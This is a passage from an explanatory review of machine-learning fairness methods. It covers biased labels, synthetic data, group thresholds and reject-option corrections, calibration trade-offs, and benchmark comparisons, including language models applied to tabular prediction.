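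A numerical example in the paper shows how labels can conceal much of the gap between age groups. Suppose 100 applicants in each age group have negative labels, and a model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that 20 younger applicants received callbacks only because of their age, and 20 older applicants missed out because of theirs. The model selected 15 applicants from each of these two sets of 20. Once their labels are corrected, the younger group has 45 false positives among 120 negatives (37.5%) and the older group has 5 among 80 (6.3%). The gap is now 31 points, although the model's decisions have not changed.

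The two tests disagreed more when Sariola and colleagues removed more of the older applicants who had received callbacks, which doubled the discrimination in the data. The random forest then appeared to favour older applicants by 3.8 points on the original labels, but younger ones by 13.3 points on the repaired labels. In another experiment, they changed the mix so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that attracted callbacks. The neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

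Random deletion equalises the callback rates without identifying which callbacks were unfair. The younger applicants who benefited from their age still have positive labels, and many of the older applicants who were denied callbacks because of theirs still have negative ones. Reweighing has the same limitation, so it might produce a similar illusion of fairness, but Sariola and colleagues did not test it.

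The evidence has other limits. The repaired labels are estimates, and nobody knows which fictitious applicants deserved a callback. The researchers used the same method to repair the training and test labels, which gives models trained on repaired labels an advantage. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUCs just under 0.6 before any correction. Still, the study shows that substantial discrimination can occur despite equal rates in the training data, and even despite a favourable result on a fairness test.

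### Collecting better data

Sariola and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect data rigorously and can't rely on simple repairs. The data they need depends on what is wrong with the existing data. More records of the same kind reduce chance errors but don't correct wrong labels or make the features more informative.

Developers can address wrong labels by having them checked independently or, as with the hospital tool, by choosing a better outcome to predict. A lender could add rent payment records for applicants with little credit history. It could also learn about people it normally rejects by approving a small random sample of them and seeing who repays, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

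An audit study can reveal how much a characteristic affects employers' decisions, because the researchers control everything else on the CV. But a callback is only an employer's first reaction. Fictitious applicants never start work, so the data can't show who would do the job well.

### Creating synthetic data

A developer who can't collect more records may generate artificial ones. Kamiran and Calders mention SMOTE, a technique that creates new records of a rare class instead of duplicating existing ones. It picks a real record, finds a similar one with the same label, and creates a new one with values between theirs. For example, it might use two successful recruits with three and five years of experience to create an artificial recruit with four.

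Generating artificial cases can stop a model from memorising a few duplicated people, but it adds no new evidence about the group. If the company generated 375 artificial recruits from its 25 real ones, treating all 400 as real would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for B's success rate, when the correct figure would still be 10 points. Generating a case from two neighbouring cases with the same wrong label would also produce a third mislabelled case.

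Another approach adds a copy of every record with only the group changed. Each person hired from A, for example, is matched by an otherwise identical person hired from B. The company's 1,000 records become 2,000, with 1,000 in each group and a hiring rate of 40% in both. Group membership would then no longer help a model predict who was hired.

However, each twin keeps the original's other features, including the side of town. The hiring rate would still be 29% in the north and 48% in the south, so a model with a cut-off of 0.4 would continue to reject 90% of the real applicants from B.

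## How can a trained model's outputs be corrected?

A model trained on data with equal hiring rates across groups can still reject almost everyone in one group. Post-processing changes the model's decisions but not the model itself, so it also works on a product whose supplier won't share the training data. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies separate thresholds for each group to predictions of who will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. It suggests that this may suit clinics with few resources, because they can keep their existing models and routines.

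### Changing the uncertain decisions

Reject-option classification changes only the decisions that the model is least sure about. In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) assume a simple form of discrimination, in which a manager judges each applicant on merit, then adds a little to the score of anyone from group A and subtracts the same amount for anyone from group B. This doesn't change the outcome for applicants far above or below the cutoff, so the unfair decisions are those about people close to it.

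The correction reverses the manager's adjustment. If the cut-off is 0.5, the developer might define a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, the program accepts everyone from B and rejects everyone from A. Outside it, the model's decision stands. This is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A. It is also equivalent to treating a wrongful rejection as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful acceptance in B (0.6/0.4), and a wrongful acceptance as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful rejection in A.

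The width of the band is hard to choose. Kamiran and colleagues say a developer could estimate it from data free of discrimination, or ask an expert to examine the borderline cases. Otherwise, the developer widens the band until the gap in selection rates is small enough on a separate set of records. This assumes, as reweighing does, that the gap should not exist. Like Jiang and Nachum's weights, the method also assumes that the manager treated everyone in B alike.

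A more selective variant compares each person in the band with the most similar people in the other group and adopts their majority outcome, so a woman gets the decision that most of the men similar to her received. Another variant trains several different models and treats a case as uncertain if their predictions differ. *Model-based and actual independence* reports that reject-option classification became much fairer when modified to equalise the actual decisions instead of the model's estimated probabilities.

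Kamiran and colleagues also trained models on the Dutch census of 1971 and tested them on the census of 2001, when the gap in economic status between men and women was less than half as large. As they widened the band, accuracy on the 2001 data rose until the gap in the predictions had fallen to about 20 percentage points, and then declined. The rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the 1971 labels were wrong, because women's working lives had changed in the meantime.

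A symmetrical band is not always the most accurate way to equalise selection rates. According to *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), if the scores are people's true chances, the best thresholds for demographic parity are

threshold for A = ½ + t/(2 × A's share of the population)

threshold for B = ½ − t/(2 × B's share of the population)

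where t is the number that makes the selection rates equal. At the invented company, A makes up 60% of applicants and B 40%. If t were 0.12, the thresholds would be 0.6 for A and 0.35 for B. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing its selection rate by one point affects fewer people. The two thresholds are equally far from ½ only if the groups are the same size.

### Equalising error rates at random

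Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that equalises error rates, instead of selection rates, across groups. It replaces the model's decision with a "derived predictor", a new rule that can use only the model's output and the person's group, and may include some randomness.

Suppose a model gives only a yes or a no, and groups A and B each have 300 applicants, half of them qualified. In group A, the model approves 120 of the 150 qualified applicants and 30 of the 150 unqualified ones, so its true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.2. In group B, it approves 90 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants, so the rates are 0.6 and 0.2.

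The developer can plot these rates on a graph, with the false positive rate across and the true positive rate up. Four simple rules for A give the corners of a region:

| Rule for A | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the model's decisions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reverse the model's decisions | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 |

The company can reach any point inside the region by choosing among these rules at random for each applicant. Hardt and colleagues prove that no derived predictor can reach a point outside it. B's region has corners at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.4) in place of A's middle two.

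Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a quantity within limits, can find the best such point. In this example, B's region lies entirely inside A's, and the point with the fewest errors is B's current point.

The company therefore has to move A to B's point. If it keeps a share p of A's approvals and approves a share q of A's rejections, p and q must satisfy

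0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2

The solution is p = 0.73 and q = 0.07, so the company randomly rejects about 27% of the applicants from A whom the model approved and approves about 7% of those it rejected. On average, 40 of the 150 approved applicants are now rejected, 32 of whom are qualified. Ten of the 150 rejected applicants are now approved, eight of whom are unqualified. A ends up with 90 qualified and 30 unqualified people approved, the same as B. A's error rate rises from 20% to 30% and B gains nothing, which is known as levelling down.

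Hardt and colleagues argue that the requirement gives companies a reason to improve their predictions for the group they predict worst, since that group limits how well they can predict for everyone. If the company found a better test for applicants from B, it could also stop turning away so many good applicants from A. Until then, it would reject qualified applicants from A because its model predicts poorly for B.

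### Using separate thresholds on a score

A score gives the company more options than a yes or a no. Suppose the same model sorts applicants into four score bands and approves the top two:

| Score band | A: qualified / unqualified | B: qualified / unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 / 6 | 30 / 6 |
| Upper middle | 60 / 24 | 60 / 24 |
| Lower middle | 15 / 36 | 30 / 36 |
| Bottom | 15 / 84 | 30 / 84 |

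Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so the company can leave A's threshold alone and lower B's by one band. It then approves 120 of the 150 qualified applicants in B, the same 80% as in A. It also approves 36 more unqualified applicants, and B's error rate rises from 30% to 32%. Without the scores, the company would have to approve half of B's rejected applicants at random to reach 80%. It would then approve 60 more unqualified applicants instead of 36, and B's error rate would rise to 40%.

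Here, one threshold per group happens to give exactly equal rates. With a finely graded score, the developer can set each group's threshold to give any desired true positive rate, so equal opportunity does not require random decisions.

Equalized odds usually requires deciding some cases at random. Each threshold gives one point on a graph of the two error rates, and together these points form the group's ROC curve. With one threshold per group, equalized odds can be satisfied only where the groups' curves meet, which may be only at the two useless ends, where everyone is rejected or everyone is approved. Otherwise, at least one group needs a point below its curve, which takes two thresholds. The company approves everyone in that group above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between.

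In the example, the company could always approve A's top band, always reject its bottom band, and approve 40% of the two middle bands. The middle bands contain 75 qualified and 60 unqualified people, so this approves 30 qualified and 24 unqualified people. Together with the top band, that makes 90 qualified and 30 unqualified, which matches B. A's error rate is still 30%, but applicants in the top band are now certain to be approved, whereas without scores every approved applicant in A had a 27% chance of losing their place.

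How well the correction works depends on the original score. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is close to the best possible, the corrected rule is close to the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) shows that when the score is further from the best possible, correcting the model after training can give far worse results than building equalized odds into training.

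Suppose, for example, that the company can use only one test. A written exam is slightly more accurate overall but predicts poorly for B, while a work sample is almost as accurate and works equally well for both groups. Ordinary training would produce a model that uses the exam, and no later change to the thresholds could recover the information the work sample would have provided. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend post-processing only when a developer can no longer invest in better features and more data.

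### What the constraints cost an imaginary lender

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates, corresponded to an 18% risk of default by this definition.

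The researchers then imagined a lender that makes money on borrowers whose risk of default is below 18% and loses money on the rest. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid (82/18). The researchers calculated the most profitable thresholds under different rules.

| Rule | How the lender decides | Share of maximum profit |
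|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A threshold for each group at the score where 82% don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | A threshold for each group that approves the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two thresholds for each group, with random decisions between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | A threshold for each group that approves the same share of people | 69.8% |

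Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, Black people who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than others who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity removed the difference at less than a quarter of demographic parity's cost in profit. Equalized odds was more expensive than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. It also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get loans.

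Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage of equal opportunity that the lender bears the cost of poor predictions. A lender that maximises profit may reject most of a small group rather than work out who in it is creditworthy. Under equal opportunity, it would have to approve more people from that group, including more who default, until it learned to predict who would repay.

The percentages apply only to this imaginary lender. Real lenders care about default on the new loan, and near the 620 cut-off that risk was only about 2%. The researchers chose default on any account because its higher rate made the differences between the rules easier to see.

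### Keeping scores calibrated

When a judge or doctor uses a model's score as an estimate of risk, the score needs to be calibrated, so that 0.7 means the same chance in every group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) points out that users otherwise have a reason to take race into account when they interpret the score. Calibration and equalized odds conflict unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, so the paper examines how much of equalized odds can be preserved while keeping the scores calibrated.

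They measure errors with average scores. Suppose half of A and a quarter of B are suitable for a job, and a calibrated model gives these averages:

| | Suitable people in A | Unsuitable people in A | Suitable people in B | Unsuitable people in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| After the correction | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Suitable people in B get lower scores than suitable people in A. If the developer can't improve the model for B, the only way to close this gap is to make the scores for A less informative. The method picks some of A's applicants at random and replaces their scores with A's base rate, 0.5. This keeps the scores calibrated, because half of any random selection from A is suitable. The share of scores to replace is

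(0.70 − 0.55) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.75

Three-quarters of A's applicants therefore receive a score that contains no information about them. This closes the gap between the groups' suitable applicants but doubles the gap between their unsuitable ones, from 0.15 to 0.30.

Equalising the average scores of unsuitable people instead would be impossible. The average in B would have to rise from 0.15 to 0.30, but giving everyone in B the group's base rate would raise it only to 0.25. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalise the average COMPAS scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. Even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have closed the gap.

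The method worked better on a set of 906 heart patients, where the researchers compared middle-aged people with older ones. They equalised a combined error score in which a missed condition counted three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups' scores were already similar, so little had to change. But the groups still had different mixes of the two errors.

Pleiss and colleagues criticise their own method because it makes predictions worse for one group and picks the affected members at random. They also prove that no other method can keep calibration and equalise the chosen error with fewer mistakes. They suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better in practice.

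The conflict is less severe if everyone knows the decision threshold in advance. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows how to adjust a score so that it is calibrated and also gives equal error rates at one known threshold. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity, which involves the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved people who are qualified, because calibrated scores don't guarantee equal PPVs after the company applies a threshold.

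The four score bands show why. Suppose each applicant's score is the share of people in their group and band who are qualified, which makes the scores calibrated. A cut-off of 0.5 approves the top two bands in both groups, but 80% of those approved from A are qualified (120 of 150) and only 75% of those approved from B (90 of 120). *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact method for removing such differences. It finds the most accurate decisions for which the share of approved people who are qualified is the same in both groups, and likewise for rejected people. These decisions may have to be partly random.

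Developers can meet more fairness requirements at once if they accept small gaps between groups. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the method of overlapping regions to allow such gaps. Their program finds target error rates for each group that keep every gap within a chosen limit, then reaches those targets while changing as few decisions as possible. On COMPAS and a census dataset, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together.

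### Knowing who belongs to which group

Most of these methods require each applicant's group membership when the decision is made. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their race or sex, which raises legal and moral questions. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that reject-option methods can also use the uncertain band to make decisions about similar people more consistent.

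Some versions do not require a person's group as an input. The method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) can instead use a model that predicts both the outcome and the group from the person's other features. In the paper's experiments, the corrected decisions were generally fairer when those predictions were calibrated. This approach will work poorly where the features reveal little about the group.

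Group records may also be wrong. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) examines the case where a company sets up the correction with unreliable records but knows each new applicant's true group. Suppose 20% of the group records in the earlier yes-or-no example are wrong at random. Each recorded group then contains some members of the other, so the true positive rates appear to be 76% and 64% instead of 80% and 60%. Because the model looks fairer than it is, the correction is too mild and reduces the true gap only from 20 points to about 7.

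Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction never widens the gaps if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the group records must be unrelated to the model's predictions. Second, the error rates in the two groups must add up to no more than 100%. Violating the first condition moderately, or the second even very slightly, can make the corrected model less fair than the original. For example, a program that guesses ethnicity from surnames would probably meet the conditions if the model predicted creditworthiness from income, but it might not if the program and the model used the same features.

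The guarantee does not cover errors in new applicants' group records. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) considers a system that has only a version of each person's group that was scrambled to protect privacy. Applying the standard correction to the scrambled groups does not ensure equalized odds for the real groups, so the paper changes the calculation to account for the scrambling.

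Setting thresholds also requires enough people with known outcomes in each group. If half of the company's 25 recruits from B did well, the developer would have to estimate B's true positive rate from only 12 or 13 people. If that rate were actually 60%, the estimate's standard error would be about 14 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues leave this sampling error out of their analysis.

### Thresholds set with the wrong labels

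Post-processing uses recorded labels to measure the error rates it equalises. Hardt and colleagues warn that these labels may be unreliable or biased. How much this matters depends on the fairness measure and on which labels are wrong.

In the example with four score bands, suppose managers wrongly marked a random 30% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Those still marked qualified would be a representative sample of B's qualified applicants, so B's recorded true positive rate would still be about 60%, and a developer aiming for equal opportunity would correctly lower B's threshold. But the wrong labels would raise B's recorded false positive rate from 20% to 29%, so a developer aiming for equalized odds would be correcting a difference in false positive rates that does not exist.

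The result is worse if managers mainly misjudged applicants with low scores. B has 60 qualified applicants in the bottom two bands. If managers marked 40 of them as unqualified, the file would list only 110 qualified people in B, and the model approves 90 of them. B's recorded true positive rate would be 82%, slightly above A's 80%. The developer would conclude that nothing needed fixing, although B's actual rate is 60%.

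### When earlier decisions filtered the data

Missing records can have the same effect as wrong labels. Suppose the table describes loan applicants, and "qualified" means that they would repay. A bank used to lend to everyone in A, but in B it lent to everyone in the top two bands and only a third of those in the lower two. It therefore has no repayment records for 40 of the 60 qualified people in B's lower two bands. Every label it has is correct, but B's true positive rate again appears to be 82%.

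Past lenders may have demanded more from B, which Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call a "disparate benefit of the doubt". If so, the creditworthy people from B in the records have unusually high scores, and a threshold that most of them pass will exclude many creditworthy people from B who never got a loan. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, a model corrected for equal opportunity on such data will still disadvantage the same group the earlier decisions did.

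This can happen even if the bank was not generous to A. Lenders usually prefer safer borrowers in every group, so true positive rates tend to be lower among all applicants than among past borrowers. The remaining gap depends on how much further the rate falls in B than in A. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou found that the correction always set the disadvantaged group's threshold too high.

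One proposal is to correct the error rates with weights. In the example, the bank lent to one in three people in B's lower bands, so each borrower from those bands should count three times. The 20 creditworthy borrowers in the records then represent all 60, and the estimated true positive rate returns to 60%. To calculate the weights, the bank needs the applications of people it rejected, or some other description of the whole population.

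The weights work only if earlier decisions depended solely on recorded facts and chance. They would fail in the earlier example of the loan officer who relied on what applicants mentioned in conversation, because they would use borrowers with steady jobs to represent people with much less secure incomes. The weights also cannot help with a band in which the bank never lent to anyone.

Kallus and Zhou also examined records from Stop, Question and Frisk, the New York police programme of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict which people suspected of carrying a weapon had one, and imagined police using it to choose whom to search. They set a threshold for each of five racial groups so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people in each group in the records. They then used weights to estimate the rates for the city's whole population.

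| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, in the stop records | Estimate for the whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Correcting for equalized odds left somewhat smaller gaps, with city-wide estimates from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

The city-wide figures are rough because police keep no records of people they don't stop. The researchers instead weighted the stops to match the racial make-up of each precinct. This assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, people who were never stopped resembled those who were, even in the reasons officers gave for suspecting them.

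## Which corrections work best when tested side by side?

The best-supported way to equalise error rates on tabular data with reliable labels is to train the most accurate model available, then set a separate threshold for each group. It is also one of the simplest methods. Earlier comparisons mostly found no method that was best overall, partly because they did not test the methods on equal terms.

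### Why fair comparisons are difficult

Researchers often test corrections on different underlying models, so a poor correction applied to a strong model can beat a good one applied to a weak model. Corrections also differ in how much fairness they achieve. One that removes a gap completely usually loses more accuracy than one that leaves a gap of five percentage points, so comparing accuracy alone would favour the less thorough correction.

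Most of the evidence also comes from a few public datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on correcting bias in models for tabular data. Of these, 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

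Even on one dataset, results can depend on how researchers prepare the data and split it into training and test records. *FFB* (2023) attributes some of the disagreement between published results to inconsistencies in these steps. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built an early open benchmark to standardize the steps, described in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They ran each method on the same ten random splits of five datasets and found surprising variation in fairness scores between splits. One dataset, on a promotion exam for firefighters, has only 118 people, so a test set of a third of them has about 39. Swapping a few people in a test set that small can change a group's selection rate considerably.

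Ferrara split the COMPAS and Adult data 20 times. For one small group in COMPAS, a test with a fixed cut-off would have indicated a fairness violation in roughly half of the splits. A researcher who used only one split could have reached either conclusion by chance. A test that took the group's size into account gave the same result every time.

### Benchmarks without a clear winner

Friedler and colleagues found that no method was best overall for either accuracy or fairness. But many of the fairness measures were strongly correlated, so a method that did well on one often did well on others.

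Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They applied 12 methods, some with several settings (17 versions in total), to seven types of model on eight tasks from five datasets, and repeated each run 50 times. They used 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness.

| Result | Share of scenarios | Range across measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance fell significantly | 53% | 42% to 66% |
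| Fairness improved significantly | 46% | 24% to 59% |
| Both got worse | 25% | |

The best method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios. This figure is discouraging, but it comes from scoring every method on every fairness measure. Reweighing, for example, is designed to equalise selection rates, so unequal error rates do not mean that it failed to do so.

The study also used a baseline to judge the trade-off between fairness and performance. In a dataset about a Portuguese bank's marketing, 87.3% of customers did not sign up for a deposit, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 87.3% accurate and treats all groups identically, but is useless. The researchers replaced a growing share of each model's predictions with the most common answer and recorded how accuracy and fairness changed. A worthwhile correction should lose less accuracy than this replacement does for the same gain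 in fairness.

Testing on more datasets has not identified a best method either. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with standard ways to load, prepare and split them. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Combining the datasets with different protected attributes gave 136 scenarios. The researchers tested seven methods and an uncorrected model on five splits of each scenario, which required 5,440 models.

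Many of the corrections changed a score by only 0.01 or less. Learned fair representations, adversarial debiasing (which trains a model so that a second one can't infer the group from its output) and an in-processing method called grid search tended to rank well. But the rankings varied widely between scenarios, and learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. For all seven methods, the strength of the proxies in the data helped predict how much the correction would change the gap in error rates. A developer may therefore learn more from a test on data with similar proxies than from an average over many datasets.

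The best correction also depends on the fairness measure. In *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026), reweighing with logistic regression most often gave the best trade-offs between performance and equal selection rates. Equalized odds post-processing with random forests did best on the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. No method was clearly best for equal opportunity. Reweighing and equalized odds post-processing each did best on a measure close to what they were designed to equalise.

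### Comparing methods on equal terms

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compares corrections in a way that accounts for differences in both the underlying model and the degree of fairness. Hardt helped invent the threshold method they tested, but they have published their code and detailed results, so others can check the comparison.

Suppose one developer sets group thresholds on a simple model, removes the gap in error rates between groups and gets 76% accuracy. Another trains a more powerful model with a fairness penalty, leaves a gap of five points and gets 79%. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the penalty is the better correction, because the second developer also had a stronger model and didn't have to close the whole gap.

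Cruz and Hardt would first "unprocess" the model with the penalty. This means keeping its scores but choosing the thresholds for each group that make it as accurate as possible, with no fairness requirement. They could then compare it with a plain model of the same powerful type, both with and without the requirement. The results might look like this:

| Model | Accuracy with no fairness requirement | Accuracy with a five-point gap |
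|---|---|---|
| Trained with a fairness penalty | 80% (after unprocessing) | 79% |
| Trained without one | 82% | 80.5% (after setting thresholds) |

In this invented case, the plain model has better scores, and it remains more accurate when both models have the same gap.

Cruz and Hardt tested four ordinary types of model, alone and combined with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. Some combinations weren't possible, which left 20 pairings. They trained 50 versions of each pairing, with different settings, in each of 11 scenarios across six datasets, for a total of 11,000 models. The main experiments used American census surveys with 0.6 million to 2.3 million records. The tasks included predicting income, employment and commuting time, and they compared error rates across four racial groups.

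For each dataset, "Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" reset the thresholds of all 1,000 models to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness, and picked the most accurate model. It then found the most accurate group thresholds for that model at each permitted gap between groups in true or false positive rates, in steps of one percentage point. On separate test records, the result was at least as accurate as every other model at the same level of fairness, within the margin of error. The corrections could make a large difference, because without a fairness requirement the most accurate income model had a gap of 38 percentage points between racial groups.

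Allowing a small gap also makes thresholds more practical, because exact equalized odds usually requires deciding some cases at random. In one of the paper's examples, allowing a gap of five points made random decisions unnecessary.

On three of the five census tasks, though, the most accurate model used a pre-processing or in-processing method. Its scores were better, and group thresholds could then be applied to them. Some fairness methods may have improved accuracy because they used more computing. Setting thresholds takes little computing, but exponentiated gradient, an in-processing method, took about ten times as long to fit as plain gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees.

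The result covers only equalized odds, so it does not show that thresholds are the best way to equalise selection rates. Of the two pre-processing methods, one learns fair representations and the other removes correlations between the features and the protected attribute. Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing or relabelling, or use image or text data.

### Why the theoretical counterexamples did not appear

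The findings seem to conflict with the proof by Woodworth and colleagues that correcting a model after training can be far from the best solution. An extreme version of the earlier one-test example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose two groups are the same size, 98% of one and 2% of the other are qualified, and a model may use only one feature. Group membership predicts who is qualified with 98% accuracy. A skills test is right 96% of the time for both qualified and unqualified people in each group.

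Ordinary training bases predictions on group membership rather than the skills test because group membership is more accurate. Everyone in a group then has the same score, so the only way to equalise the error rates afterwards is to give both groups the same chance of approval, which would make half of all decisions wrong. Training with an equalized odds requirement would use the skills test, and only 4% of decisions would be wrong.

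The problem comes from restricting the model to one feature. If the model used both, its scores would reflect the skills test, and group thresholds could then recover the test's decisions. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that thresholds work well when the original scores are close to the best possible ones. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting probably gets close enough on tabular data, which would explain why they did not find the counterexamples in practice. If so, a developer with a weak model or too few records can't count on the same result.

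### When separate thresholds widen the gap

The census experiments had plenty of data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a widely available threshold program in eight evaluations, some with much smaller datasets. The evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health care and education, but two used the same law school data.

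Narla measured the gap in selection rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. When the gap started above 20 percentage points, setting thresholds to equalise selection rates narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases, where a case is one type of model on one evaluation. When the gap started below five points, the same procedure widened it in 3 of 4 cases. The first result counts the law school data more than once, and counting it once would change the result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

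The five failures among the large gaps all reversed when Narla checked how the gap had been measured or how the program had set the thresholds:

| Data and model | Gap before and after, original test | Gap before and after, with the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 55 → 71 points | 39 → 19 points | Leave out groups with fewer than 30 test records |
| COMPAS, random forest | 57 → 71 | 20 → 16 | Same |
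| Census income, logistic regression | 30 → 35 | 30 → 11 | Same |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30 → 37 | 30 → 8 | Same |
| Student results, random forest | 24 → 36 | 24 → 1 | Set thresholds on records not used to train the model |

The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%, so that one person could determine the whole gap between groups. Leaving out tiny groups makes the measurement more stable, but the test then no longer measures how the system treats them.

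The student result had a different cause: the random forest had almost memorised its training records, so its scores were much better on them than on new students. Thresholds that equalised selection rates on the training records therefore did not work on the test records. Setting the thresholds on separate records fixed this. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, however, this change produced smaller improvements than the original procedure in all four cases where Narla tried it.

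The evidence that thresholds harm nearly fair models is weaker. All four cases involve lending, and none compares people by race or sex. In one of the three failures, the gap rose only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two involve loans to farm businesses and compare types of business. With gradient boosting, the gap there rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. But the program was also maximising balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on borrowers who default and on those who don't. This raised the share of businesses it predicted would default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A gap of a few points is proportionally smaller at those higher rates, and the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04.

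A ratio near 1 can also hide harm. In a set of consumer loans, gradient boosting initially flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Adjusting the thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, but only by flagging about 40% of borrowers at every income level, when 20% defaulted.

The change of objective also makes Narla's estimates of accuracy losses harder to interpret. On the law school data, which record who passed the bar exam, thresholds cut a racial gap of 33 or 34 points to about one point with all three types of model. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for random forest. Narla did not test a model that maximised balanced accuracy without a fairness requirement, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the requirement itself.

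### Large language models on tabular tasks

Some researchers have proposed replacing conventional models with large language models. Developers usually turn each person's record into a written description, show the model some labelled examples and ask it for a prediction. They try to make the predictions fairer through their choice of examples, for instance by including equal numbers from each group.

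*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional corrections with eight that prompt a language model, on six tasks. The model was GPT-4o mini, with 16 examples in each prompt. On average, the conventional methods had 48% smaller gaps in selection rates, 60% smaller gaps in true positive rates and 11% higher accuracy. The difference was largest for race in the COMPAS data, where the average gap in true positive rates was 49 percentage points with the language model and less than 10 with the conventional methods.

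The overall result on the Adult dataset did not change with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Earlier studies reported more favourable results for language models, but they used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each group, which can make a model look fairer than it would be in use. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so a perfect predictor would show a gap of 20 percentage points in selection rates on ordinary test data and no gap on a balanced test set. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced to ordinary test sets, the language models' average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

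Prompts with 16 examples also leave most of the training data unused. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two small language models, which means continuing their training on all the records. This helped considerably, especially when they corrected the data first. The fine-tuned models significantly outperformed the conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance but in none of 18 comparisons of fairness. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took 1.1 hours for each task and method.

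### Benchmarks with biased labels

None of these rankings shows which method makes the best decisions if the benchmark's labels are biased. In an earlier example, managers had mislabelled 30% of group B's suitable applicants, so the learner rejected the whole group. A correction that recovered the best rule would lower accuracy by three points when measured against those labels, but it would raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to 67%.

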